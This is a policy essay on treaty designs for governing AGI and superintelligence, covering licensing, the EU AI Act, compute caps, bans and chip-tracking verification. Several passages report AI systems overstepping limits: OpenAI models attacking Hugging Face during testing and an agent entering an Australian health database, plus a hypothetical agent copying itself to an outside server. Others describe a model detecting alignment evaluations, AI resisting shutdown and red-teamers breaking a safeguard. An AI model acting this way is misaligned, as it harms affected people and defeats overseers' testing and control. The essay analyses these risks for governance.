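Aviation also shows how a treaty could deal with lax regulators. If one state licensed any company that applied, companies could move there and serve customers elsewhere over the internet. The United States stops foreign airlines from adding American routes if their home regulator falls below international standards. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise refuse to recognise licences from a country whose licensing procedure had lost its certificate.

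American and Chinese regulators would do most of the licensing. Companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the UN scientific panel's finding reported by UN News (2026). If either country stayed out of the treaty, licensing would miss a large share of the systems it was designed for. The survey also covered only nonmilitary AGI, so an army could build a system without a license under the rules its participants rated. One participant asked how a civilian agency would control military AGI, and the design includes no way to do so.

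To get a licence, the developer would have to prove that its system was safe. Participants complained that "safety" was too vague, and one suggested starting with forbidden behaviour, such as copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Examiners can test for such behaviour, but they can't prove that it will never happen. If a model passes 3,000 varied tests without a dangerous act, examiners can be 95% confident that it acts dangerously in fewer than about one task in 1,000. If customers then gave it ten million tasks a day, it could still act dangerously nearly 10,000 times a day. Examiners calculate the limit by dividing three by the number of tests, so to show a rate below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a dangerous act.

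Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The panel cited work by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, showing that Claude 3.7 often detected that it was in an alignment evaluation. A licence should therefore depend on safeguards outside the model as well as on its test results. For example, the licence for a system that manages a company's accounts could require a person to approve every payment above a set amount.

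Testing before *release* may also come too late. OpenAI was still testing its models when they attacked Hugging Face. A treaty should require a secure test environment before the first dangerous-capability test, and a further check before the developer uses the model internally. Otherwise, a company could run its most capable system for months without a licence because it had not released anything.

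### Certification

A licence gives permission, while a certificate shows other people what a system or procedure has achieved. The panel wanted international certification to verify that an AGI is aligned with human values, controlled and non-deceptive. Glenn considers such verification essential for trust between countries. But the panel also reported that leading developers had no workable proposal for preventing AGI's main risks with high confidence. If the panel was right, a certifier would have to either reject every applicant, which would turn the scheme into a ban, or issue certificates that claimed more than anyone knew.

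The way out is to certify less. Examiners can check who has access to a model, whether the developer can shut down every copy, and whether it keeps records that allow others to reconstruct a decision. They can also establish that a particular version passed particular tests. A treaty could limit the claim expressly:

A certificate lists the version tested, the tests it passed and when the certificate expires. It is not a finding that the system is safe or aligned.

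This would disappoint a government that wanted a seal of approval, but it would make false confidence less likely. It would also let certification begin before researchers solve alignment.

### The observatory and incident reports

Parts of an observatory already exist. The UN's scientific panel will report every year, and *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) points to the AI capability indicators of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That was about two months after the attack, so the panel can work faster than its annual timetable suggests.

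The observatory has no right to companies' private data. Public benchmark scores show little about unannounced models, for which a warning would be most valuable. The treaty could require each state to collect a few figures from its developers every three months, including their largest training runs, the results of dangerous-capability tests and the share of their AI research that AI does. The observatory could publish totals and give the details only to governments, which would protect some trade secrets.

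None of the 41 measures clearly requires developers to report accidents, although some call for logs or automatic pauses. This is a serious omission because the victims may be abroad. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. A treaty should specify who must tell the Australian government about such a breach, and how quickly.

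Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states adopted a convention requiring each party to notify others of an accident whose radiation could affect them, and it entered into force the following month. The convention is a hopeful precedent for an AI treaty because states agreed on notification much faster than they usually agree on inspections, and they didn't have to define a dangerous reactor. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the two countries may accept a duty to report incidents even while they disagree about global governance.

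The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm, such as a death, but an international rule should also cover near misses. If an AI agent copies itself to an outside server and an engineer deletes the copy an hour later, nobody has been harmed, but every other developer needs to know how the agent got out.

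### AI that improves itself

In his slides, Glenn estimates that "mid" AGI, which could rewrite itself, is two to five years away, and warns that without regulation it might be impossible to turn off. In the survey, 41% gave the highest rating to requiring human supervision. The project's first phase had gone further, finding that limits on research, though controversial, might be needed to allow time for solutions, according to the University of Turku's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*.

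A ban on using AI to improve AI would disrupt ordinary work. The panel noted in 2025 that companies were increasingly using their most powerful models to speed up AI research. A rule therefore has to distinguish between an AI that suggests a better training method to an engineer and one that tests the method, adopts it and trains its successor by itself. One participant would let an AGI propose improvements but allow only its developers to put them into the next version.

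The treaty also needs to define "human supervision". Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 changes a day to the code that trains its next model, and 20 engineers each spend eight hours reviewing them. The engineers would have less than a minute per change, so they would mostly be approving changes without properly checking them. A treaty could require the developer to freeze a version at set intervals and repeat the safety tests before agents may continue from it. It could also forbid agents to alter the tests, the logs or the off-switch, whoever approves the change. These limits would slow the developer down, which is part of their purpose.

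Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, has proposed a simpler test, which Glenn includes in his slides. Under this test, people should shut down an AI that can improve itself by rewriting its own code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, without human involvement. Requiring all four abilities avoids shutting down useful systems, but by the time an AI had all four, it might also be able to resist being shut down. A treaty could instead require an extra safeguard for each ability, such as spending limits on an agent that can acquire resources, and reserve shutdown for systems that have several.

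### The European route

The AI Act achieves much of this without a tier for AGI. It presumes that general-purpose models above its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that they will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it is highly capable or has many business users.

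All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Those with the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks. Loss of control is Glenn's main reason for wanting a separate tier, and the EU already requires these developers to address it without deciding whether any of their models is AGI.

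| Duty | Proposals for AGI | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | National licence under a procedure that the UN certifies | No licence; the developer notifies the Commission |
| Testing | The developer proves safety first | The developer tests the model and reduces its risks; the Commission can run its own evaluation |
| Certification | International certificate of security and alignment | None; a voluntary code helps developers show compliance |
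| Monitoring progress | Global observatory | The Commission's AI Office, with scientific advisers |
| Incidents | Logs and automatic pauses | Reports of serious incidents |
| Self-improvement | Human supervision | No specific limit, but developers must address loss of control |

The 2026 amendment left these duties in place. It took effect on 27 July and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses but not those for general-purpose models, as National Law Review notes. It also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until August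 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that it can evaluate models even before release. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests covered security and outside evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training material. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*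 (2026).

This is quick work for a new regulator, but it doesn't yet show that the rules make models safer. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. That may be enough to question the leading developers, but it is hardly enough to repeat their tests.

The Act also depends on Europe's market, because it covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on sale in the EU, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Californian developer that sells a model there therefore has duties under the Act, even though the United States has joined no treaty. But a company that uses a model only for its own research and sells nothing based on it can largely avoid these duties, and the Act excludes military systems. A treaty that borrows the European rules should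 extend them to models that companies use only internally, because runaway self-improvement would probably start with such models.

### Disputes over whether general AI has arrived

If a treaty's duties begin when somebody builds AGI, its parties have to agree that this has happened, and they probably wouldn't. The 2024 survey report and the panel's terms of reference stated that AGI did not exist. By May 2026, Glenn was reporting that some people thought it did, and Fair Observer had said that early forms were "already out of the test tube". *AGI*, by the AI evaluation group METR, calls it hypothetical.

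More evidence about what models can do won't end this dispute, because people are applying different definitions. Take M, the invented model that beats the median adult on 700 of 1,000 tasks but in only four of ten domains:

- M is AGI under the panel's summary, since mathematics, programming and writing are diverse tasks.
- Under the panel's introduction, which requires *most* cognitive tasks, the answer depends on whether examiners count tasks or domains.
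- *A Definition of AGI* requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. M fails because it can't remember earlier conversations. That framework gives ten abilities equal weight, so a system with no long-term memory could never score above 90%, however brilliant it was at everything else.
- OpenAI's charter of 2018 requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. M completes only two in five freelance jobs to a professional standard, so it falls short.

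Money would make agreement harder. A developer that needs a licence for AGI has a reason to deny having built it, though it may also tell investors that it is nearly there. OpenAI and Microsoft have faced this problem in a contract that made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's board was originally to decide, but in October 2025 the companies agreed that independent experts would have to verify any declaration. Rival governments would need independent verification too.

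The treaty could therefore have the observatory name a panel of experts to decide disputed cases by majority vote within, say, 60 days. The duties should apply while the panel deliberates, or developers would gain from delay. The panel would settle individual cases, but states would fight over who sat on it, and a government that lost an important vote might leave the treaty.

Glenn argues that negotiations have to start before AGI exists because treaties take years, even though some people think rules are premature. He is right about starting early, but countries could still disagree about whether an early treaty's trigger has been met. Drafters could avoid this by making some duties start on a fixed date. For example, the treaty could require every developer above a certain size to report incidents from 1 January 2028, whether or not countries agreed by then that AGI existed.

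The most practical reply is to begin below the tier and add duties as a system gains particular abilities or freedoms. It also avoids the opposite extreme of the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI altogether. A treaty might use four steps:

| Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|
| A developer plans a training run above the compute threshold | Notify the authority and secure the model |
| Training ends | Test for dangerous skills before any use, including internal use |
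| The developer wants the system to carry out long tasks without a person's approval | Obtain a licence, keep logs, prove that shutdown works and report incidents |
| The system can change itself or train a successor without approval | Stop until the authority has tested it and agreed to limits |

M would reach the third step, because it can work alone for a day or more. Its developer would need a licence, and the authority would not have to decide whether M was AGI. If the developer required a person to approve each action, M would stay at the second step despite its skills.

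These steps would place some burden on the makers of harmless models. The maker of a huge weather model, for example, would have to notify the authority and test for skills the model obviously lacks, though a short form and a few days of testing should be enough. The steps would also miss small models that become dangerous without crossing the compute threshold, so the authority would need a power like the Commission's to designate them individually.

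## Prohibiting superintelligence

If Glenn and Miotti are right that nobody could correct a superintelligence, a ban that takes effect only once it exists comes too late. By the time tests showed what a new model could do, someone could have stolen it, or it could already be acting on its own. Under the summary that Sanders and Casar released, their new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which under their definition might require officials to delete a system able to overthrow the government.

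Every serious text therefore restricts the steps toward superintelligence as well. The protocol on blinding laser weapons didn't have to go that far. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that it forbids states to use or transfer these weapons but doesn't stop anyone from testing one or making one by accident. That is tolerable because a laser in a laboratory blinds nobody until someone aims it. Their own draft, the full version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement, also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, which means drafters have to decide which activities those are.

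### The 2023 compute cap

Article II of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would have states prohibit any system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (the "moratorium threshold") and regulate systems above 10²¹ (the "danger threshold"). Between the two thresholds, a developer would have to show that it followed safeguards such as outside audits and forecasts of dangerous abilities. Another paragraph would ban human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence alike, however much compute they need.

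The cap was strict for its time. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would have been legal but regulated. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the moratorium threshold. Since the article forbids possession and use as well as development, OpenAI would have had to delete GPT-4. The draft sets no penalties of its own, so each state would enforce the rules at home and report suspected violators to the UN Security Council.

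The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, because better methods would make it less effective. If methods improve threefold a year, a threshold that nobody had lowered since 2023 would now permit a model about as good as the original GPT-4.

The draft also defines FLOP too narrowly, as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers do most of their training with shorter numbers, which are faster to process, so the cap, read literally, would miss most of the computing used to train a large model. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting operations in any number format.

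### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

The institute released its agreement in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. Its duties also depend on training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, with its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing; the developer may use only listed methods |
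| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the coalition's technical body makes an exception |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP |

The lowest limit is meant to avoid restricting hobbyists. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach it.

Many models in use were trained with more compute than the ban line allows. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the line by mid-2025. People could keep running these models, which the 2023 treaty would not allow, but nobody could train a new one on the same scale. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they settled for limiting compute and set the line low to leave a margin for error. They cite the Washington Naval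 Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below what states already had and required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

A compute cap alone would not be enough for the decades the authors think a halt might need. At a threefold efficiency gain each year, an unmonitored training run of 10²² FLOP could match today's run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold.

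Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored sites. The technical body would class each kind of restricted research as "controlled", which states must monitor, or "prohibited", which nobody may fund, publish or teach. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities.

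That last condition is harder to apply than it looks. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation between languages. An official reading the paper that year could reasonably have classified the work as applications research and allowed it.

Each state would set its own penalties for prohibited research, in proportion to the offence and high enough to deter it. According to the proposal, these may have to be severe. If a state seemed to be building superintelligence, the agreement would allow sanctions against it first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attacks on its AI facilities.

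The draft also lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models couldn't obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. By September 2026, the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* warned that models can automate research to build smarter AI. Scher and colleagues accept that once such models exist, an agreement has to control how people run them as well as how they train new ones, which would be more intrusive. Anyone who uses the draft now should add those controls.

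### The British bill

ControlAI's bill has no fixed compute limit. It regulates three kinds of precursor, each in a different way:

| Precursor | Example | Rule | Maximum penalty for breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute | Suppliers that the minister designates record who uses it, how much and why | A civil penalty in proportion to the failure |
| Skill | Breaking into networks without human direction | Developers take precautions against improving it | A fine that the minister sets |
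| Accelerant | AI that does AI research largely by itself | Nobody may pursue it | Life imprisonment |

The precautions for skills include filtering dangerous material out of the training data and making sure training doesn't reward those skills. Neglecting these precautions is punishable by a fine, but the same conduct can also fall under the bill's main offences, which carry a life sentence.

The first of these is intentionally working to develop superintelligence or to make its development easier. Section 7 extends this to any work "designed to produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill. Suppose a security company trains a model to break into its customers' networks by itself, so that the customers can fix the weaknesses it finds. Because the company wants the model to get better at this, it commits the offence if the improvement is material. The bill expressly rules out the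 defence that the work was beneficial.

The second offence is recklessness. Prosecutors must show that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence, and that a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. This is easier to prove because the bill presumes risk after a material improvement in a precursor skill. The bill also treats a related failure to take precautions as proof of recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. A developer that skipped a data filter, and whose model then became better at hacking, could be convicted even if it had only wanted to build a better chatbot.

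The maximum fine for a company is £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A firm with a turnover of £10 billion could pay £1 billion, plus nearly £1.4 million for each day it continued. The court would also have to confiscate the models, code and hardware involved and order their destruction, unless it needed them as evidence.

These offences concern development, so they don't deal well with a finished model that is already dangerous. Section 29 largely addresses this by letting the minister order a developer to stop using a model for up to six months if a precursor skill comes close to threatening national security. The minister can make this order even if the developer has broken no rule, and can renew it.

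### The American ban and pause

Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves them.

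The end of the pause depends on staffing and paperwork, neither of which makes AI safer. A president could let AI companies resume work by quickly filling the posts and issuing weak rules, or keep them stopped by leaving a few posts empty. A treaty that copied this arrangement should tie the end of the pause to specific safeguards, such as a working system for testing models before release.

It is also unclear how the bill treats its "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that have them, while Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. This matters to developers because a ban could take an existing product off the market, whereas a warning sign leads to closer monitoring.

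### How much other AI a ban leaves alone

Supporters of these bans often reassure people that other AI could continue. Miotti wants it to keep developing, and Casar told reporters that his bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. Five projects show how far the bans would spare other AI. Two involve systems from earlier sections: Evo 2, the gene-design model trained with about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and M, the hypothetical general model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

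| Project | 2023 treaty | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a scan reader with 10¹⁹ FLOP | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Make a small trading program more profitable | Free | Free | Possibly a crime | Free |
| Train a new model like Evo 2 | Prohibited | Prohibited without an exception | Probably legal if people direct its work | Not paused, but possibly banned if it could help design biological weapons |
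| Train a chatbot on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 | Prohibited | Prohibited without an exception | Depends on its precursor skills | Not paused |
| Train a larger successor to M | Prohibited | Prohibited without an exception | A crime if it is designed to hack better | Paused, then subject to a charter |

The British bill could block the trading program, which would be an odd result. One of the bill's precursor skills is acquiring money independently, in amounts that could pay for staff or computers, and trading programs exist to make money. But a precursor skill must also suggest that superintelligence is near, and the fund's lawyers could argue that better trading doesn't. They would probably be right, but few funds would want to test the point when the maximum sentence is life in prison.

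The bill measures improvement in a skill but sets no starting point for a new chatbot trained from scratch, which has no skills before training. If the starting point is zero, almost any useful general model will improve materially at persuading people or writing attack software. If it is the developer's previous model, a new company has no earlier model to compare against. A treaty using this method should specify a fixed reference, such as the best model lawfully on sale on a certain date.

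All four texts would restrict general AI the most, partly by design. The 2023 treaty bans AGI by name, and Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Axios notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders and Casar announced the American plan, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI. OpenAI could argue for years about whether a successor was superintelligent, but the plan's pause would apply immediately if the successor's training reached 10²⁵ operations.

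So the reassurance is broadly true for narrow AI, with exceptions such as Evo 2. It is also mostly true for people who just want to keep using today's models, except under the 2023 treaty. It isn't true for companies that want to build better general models, including most of the world's leading AI developers. In practice, a ban on superintelligence would hold general AI near its present level. Governments may decide that this is worth it, but they shouldn't sign believing they are giving up only a technology that doesn't exist yet.

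### Objections to a ban

The most obvious drawback of a prohibition is losing the good that better AI might do. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement gives up some benefits, but they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey shows that this worry is common among experts, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is, because the researchers were giving opinions about something that has never happened.

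The benefit of a ban also depends on how much it would reduce the danger, not just on how large the danger is. Suppose a 20-year ban lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average. If better AI would have saved two million lives a year through new medicines, the ban would prevent it from saving 40 million people over the 20 years, and would still be worthwhile. At five million a year, the loss would be 100 million lives, and the ban would do more harm than good unless the calculation also counted future generations. Nobody knows these numbers well, which is a good reason to make exceptions for medicine generous and quick to grant.

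A ban could also give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues admit that a state could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is fairly close, because anyone who doubts this will compare the new powers with a future in which no superintelligence appears.

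Under the draft article, a Brazilian university that wanted to train a Portuguese language model with 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The article lists one reason for refusal, that the technical body didn't get enough access to the data, but it doesn't limit the inspectors to that reason. Either country could therefore use its veto to block a commercial rival or extract a political favour. A treaty could reduce this risk by listing the permitted reasons, requiring inspectors to give theirs in writing and letting the applicant appeal to a panel that neither country controls.

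Lawyers will object to the vagueness. People should be able to find out whether something is a crime before they do it, and that is difficult if the test is whether an expert would later see a "meaningful increase" in a model's skill. The British bill also has a drafting mistake. Section 20 attaches the fine for neglecting precautions to section 13(7), which only sets out when the minister must review a risk assessment. The offence is in section 13(9).

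Supporters can answer that criminal law often uses broad standards. British employers must protect their workers as far as is "reasonably practicable", and judges are able to apply that phrase. But the maximum prison term for breaking that duty is two years, and an offence that carries a life sentence needs a clearer rule.

The penalties also encourage concealment. Under the British bill, concealing information from the authorities carries at most two years in prison, so a developer who already faces life imprisonment has little to lose by destroying the records. To counter this, the bill requires the minister to reduce the liability of people who report their own accidents. A simpler approach would reserve the longest sentences for things a developer can't do innocently, such as hiding a data centre or knowingly training above the limit without permission, and use fines for the rest.

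Restrictions on research also raise a free speech problem. In 1979, the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the state may treat such information as secret from the moment someone works it out. A ban on publishing or teaching better training methods would reopen that question, and those methods would interest far more people than bomb designs do.

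Finally, a ban could reward whoever breaks it. Scher and colleagues write that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else might catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China did. For this reason, Roll Call reports, some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

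Voluntary restraint has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous, but the Office of Sen. Sanders says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. A company that stopped alone would lose customers to the others. National law can solve this problem among companies in the same country, but solving it between countries requires a treaty.

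Even under a treaty, states that cheated would gain some advantage, especially in research. Suppose one state secretly tripled the efficiency of its training methods each year for three years while the others obeyed the ban. The others would then need 27 times as much compute to match what it could do with the chips it already had. A few hundred researchers could achieve this without any extra data centres, so the research ban may be the easiest part of the treaty to break unnoticed.

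### How a ban could end

In October 2025, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In a draft bill on data centres, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

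The conditions are sensible as a political demand, but a treaty would have to define both scientific consensus and public support. Someone would need to decide which scientists count, whether they include employees of AI companies, and how many could disagree before there was no consensus. Public support is just as hard to define. If 65% of Americans and 40% of Indians favoured lifting the ban, the treaty would need a rule for combining those figures. In some countries, people also can't safely tell a pollster what they think.

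The legal texts are no clearer about how a ban would end. The 2023 treaty lets an international agency lift the moratorium's compute threshold once it has compelling evidence that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence, so the agency would be judging its own research. The separate ban on AGI and superintelligence has no such clause, so building either would still be illegal after the compute threshold was lifted. The American ban is permanent, and the British bill has no expiry date, although a later Congress or Parliament could repeal either.

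Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the ban, including a years-long record of success in alignment research, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. These conditions appear in their explanation rather than in the agreement itself, which has no end date. The United States and China could therefore agree between themselves to amend it and lift the ban without meeting any of the conditions.

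Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined this problem separately. He surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none of them specified a goal whose achievement would end the treaty. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early. He then graded possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit. These are five of them:

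| Condition for relaxing the limit | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Leaves states in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and other preparations have advanced | High | Medium | Medium |
| Extraordinary events lead a state to withdraw | Low | Low | High |

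Finke thinks it matters most that the limit reflects the real risk, which favours tying it to progress in safety research. But his own example shows that a test of progress can easily mislead. In one trial, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first trial, the parties would have raised the limit because of a safeguard that failed soon afterwards.

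A lack of incidents under a ban is weak evidence that it can be lifted safely, because good behaviour by the models the ban allows doesn't show how more powerful ones would behave. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends setting the conditions later because nobody can yet write good ones. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

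The weakness lies in what happens when they disagree. Under Finke's plan, a state that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to run out. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, the ban continues until both the United States and China agree to change it, so either could keep it in force long after the danger had passed. If the parties believe that a premature end could be fatal, it is safer for the limit to stay in place during a disagreement, provided that they have to keep voting on it. A clause could read:

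> The limit may rise by no more than a factor of three in any year, and only if models at the present limit have passed the tests in Annex C and two thirds of the parties agree. If they do not agree, the limit stays in force and the parties vote again within two years.

Small steps would let examiners study each new group of models before developers went further. The annex would have to require public challenges as well as private tests. The parties would also have to lower the limit whenever better methods made it too high, because otherwise AI would keep advancing without a vote to raise the limit.

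A state that loses patience might withdraw from the treaty. Finke would allow this in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. He is mainly concerned about a state outside the treaty starting to catch up, since the members would need time to respond. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing state hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips before leaving. That would be much safer for everyone else, but a government that has decided it needs AI for its survival is unlikely to give up the chips.

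## Checking compliance and enforcing the rules in each tier

A treaty can make a departing state hand over its chips only if the other parties know how many it has. Most other duties also work only if someone can detect a breach, and the evidence of a breach differs from tier to tier.

| Tier | What inspectors examine | Method | When they can detect a breach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Uses and harms | Product tests, company records, complaints, accident investigations | Sometimes before sale, often after someone is hurt | Compensation, recall, national fines |
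| General AI | Training runs, test results and logs | Reports before training, checks at data centres, tests of the model | Before, during or soon after training | A halt to training, loss of a licence, shutdown |
| Superintelligence | Precursors only: chips, data centres and research | Chip tracking, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence services | Usefully, only before it exists | Seizure of chips, prosecution, sanctions, force |

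If the developer of M trains a successor without permission, the training run shows up in chip use and electricity bills, and examiners can test the resulting model. For superintelligence, inspectors can check only the precursors, which also have ordinary uses.

### Following the chips

The most detailed plan for the top tier is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. It relies mainly on tracking chips, whose capacity Scher and colleagues measure in "H100-equivalents". Their plan has four parts:

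1. States find every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared site.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to those sites.
3. Inspectors check what the chips at each site are doing.
4. Interviews, whistleblowers and surprise inspections help to uncover whatever a state has hidden.

The largest groups of AI chips should be easy to find. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. To find groups that small, authorities would have to rely on sales records, owners' reports and undercover purchases. Smuggled chips are the hardest to track, and Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably already been smuggled into China.

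The draft contradicts itself about how long this would take. Article V gives each state 120 days to find and consolidate every group above the limit, but according to an appendix, authorities would probably need two years for groups of 16 to 100 chips. A state that followed the appendix's schedule would be in breach from day 121, so drafters should put the longer schedule in Article V.

New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate production. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and two or three firms make most of the memory they need. The main exception is China's growing chip industry, so inspectors would need access there as well. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and owners would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

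At the declared sites, the parties want to know whether the chips are running existing models, which the draft allows, or training a new one. Training requires much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could install slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. They could also measure power use, or rerun a sample of the work that the operator has declared and compare the results. If an operator disguised 1% of its work, a random sample of 300 pieces would have a 95% chance of including at least one disguised piece. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, and these could reach the draft's ban line of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so inspectors would have to sample every few days. Where they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

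Chip checks reveal little about research, which may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Twenty interviewers, each seeing two people a day, could interview them all twice a year. But the draft lets a researcher's own government oversee the interview, to prevent misconduct, and few people would reveal a secret state project with one of its officials listening.

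Whistleblowers may be more useful for that reason. Under the draft, they could report anonymously, their confidentiality agreements would not bind them, and other parties would offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues also considered paying them, but thought governments might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

A credible report could lead to a surprise inspection, which the draft calls a challenge inspection. The suspected state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. However, every member of the executive council must consent to the inspection. The council initially consists of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. An AI treaty should copy that rule, or at least deny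 a vote to the state under suspicion.

### What sixteen chips can do

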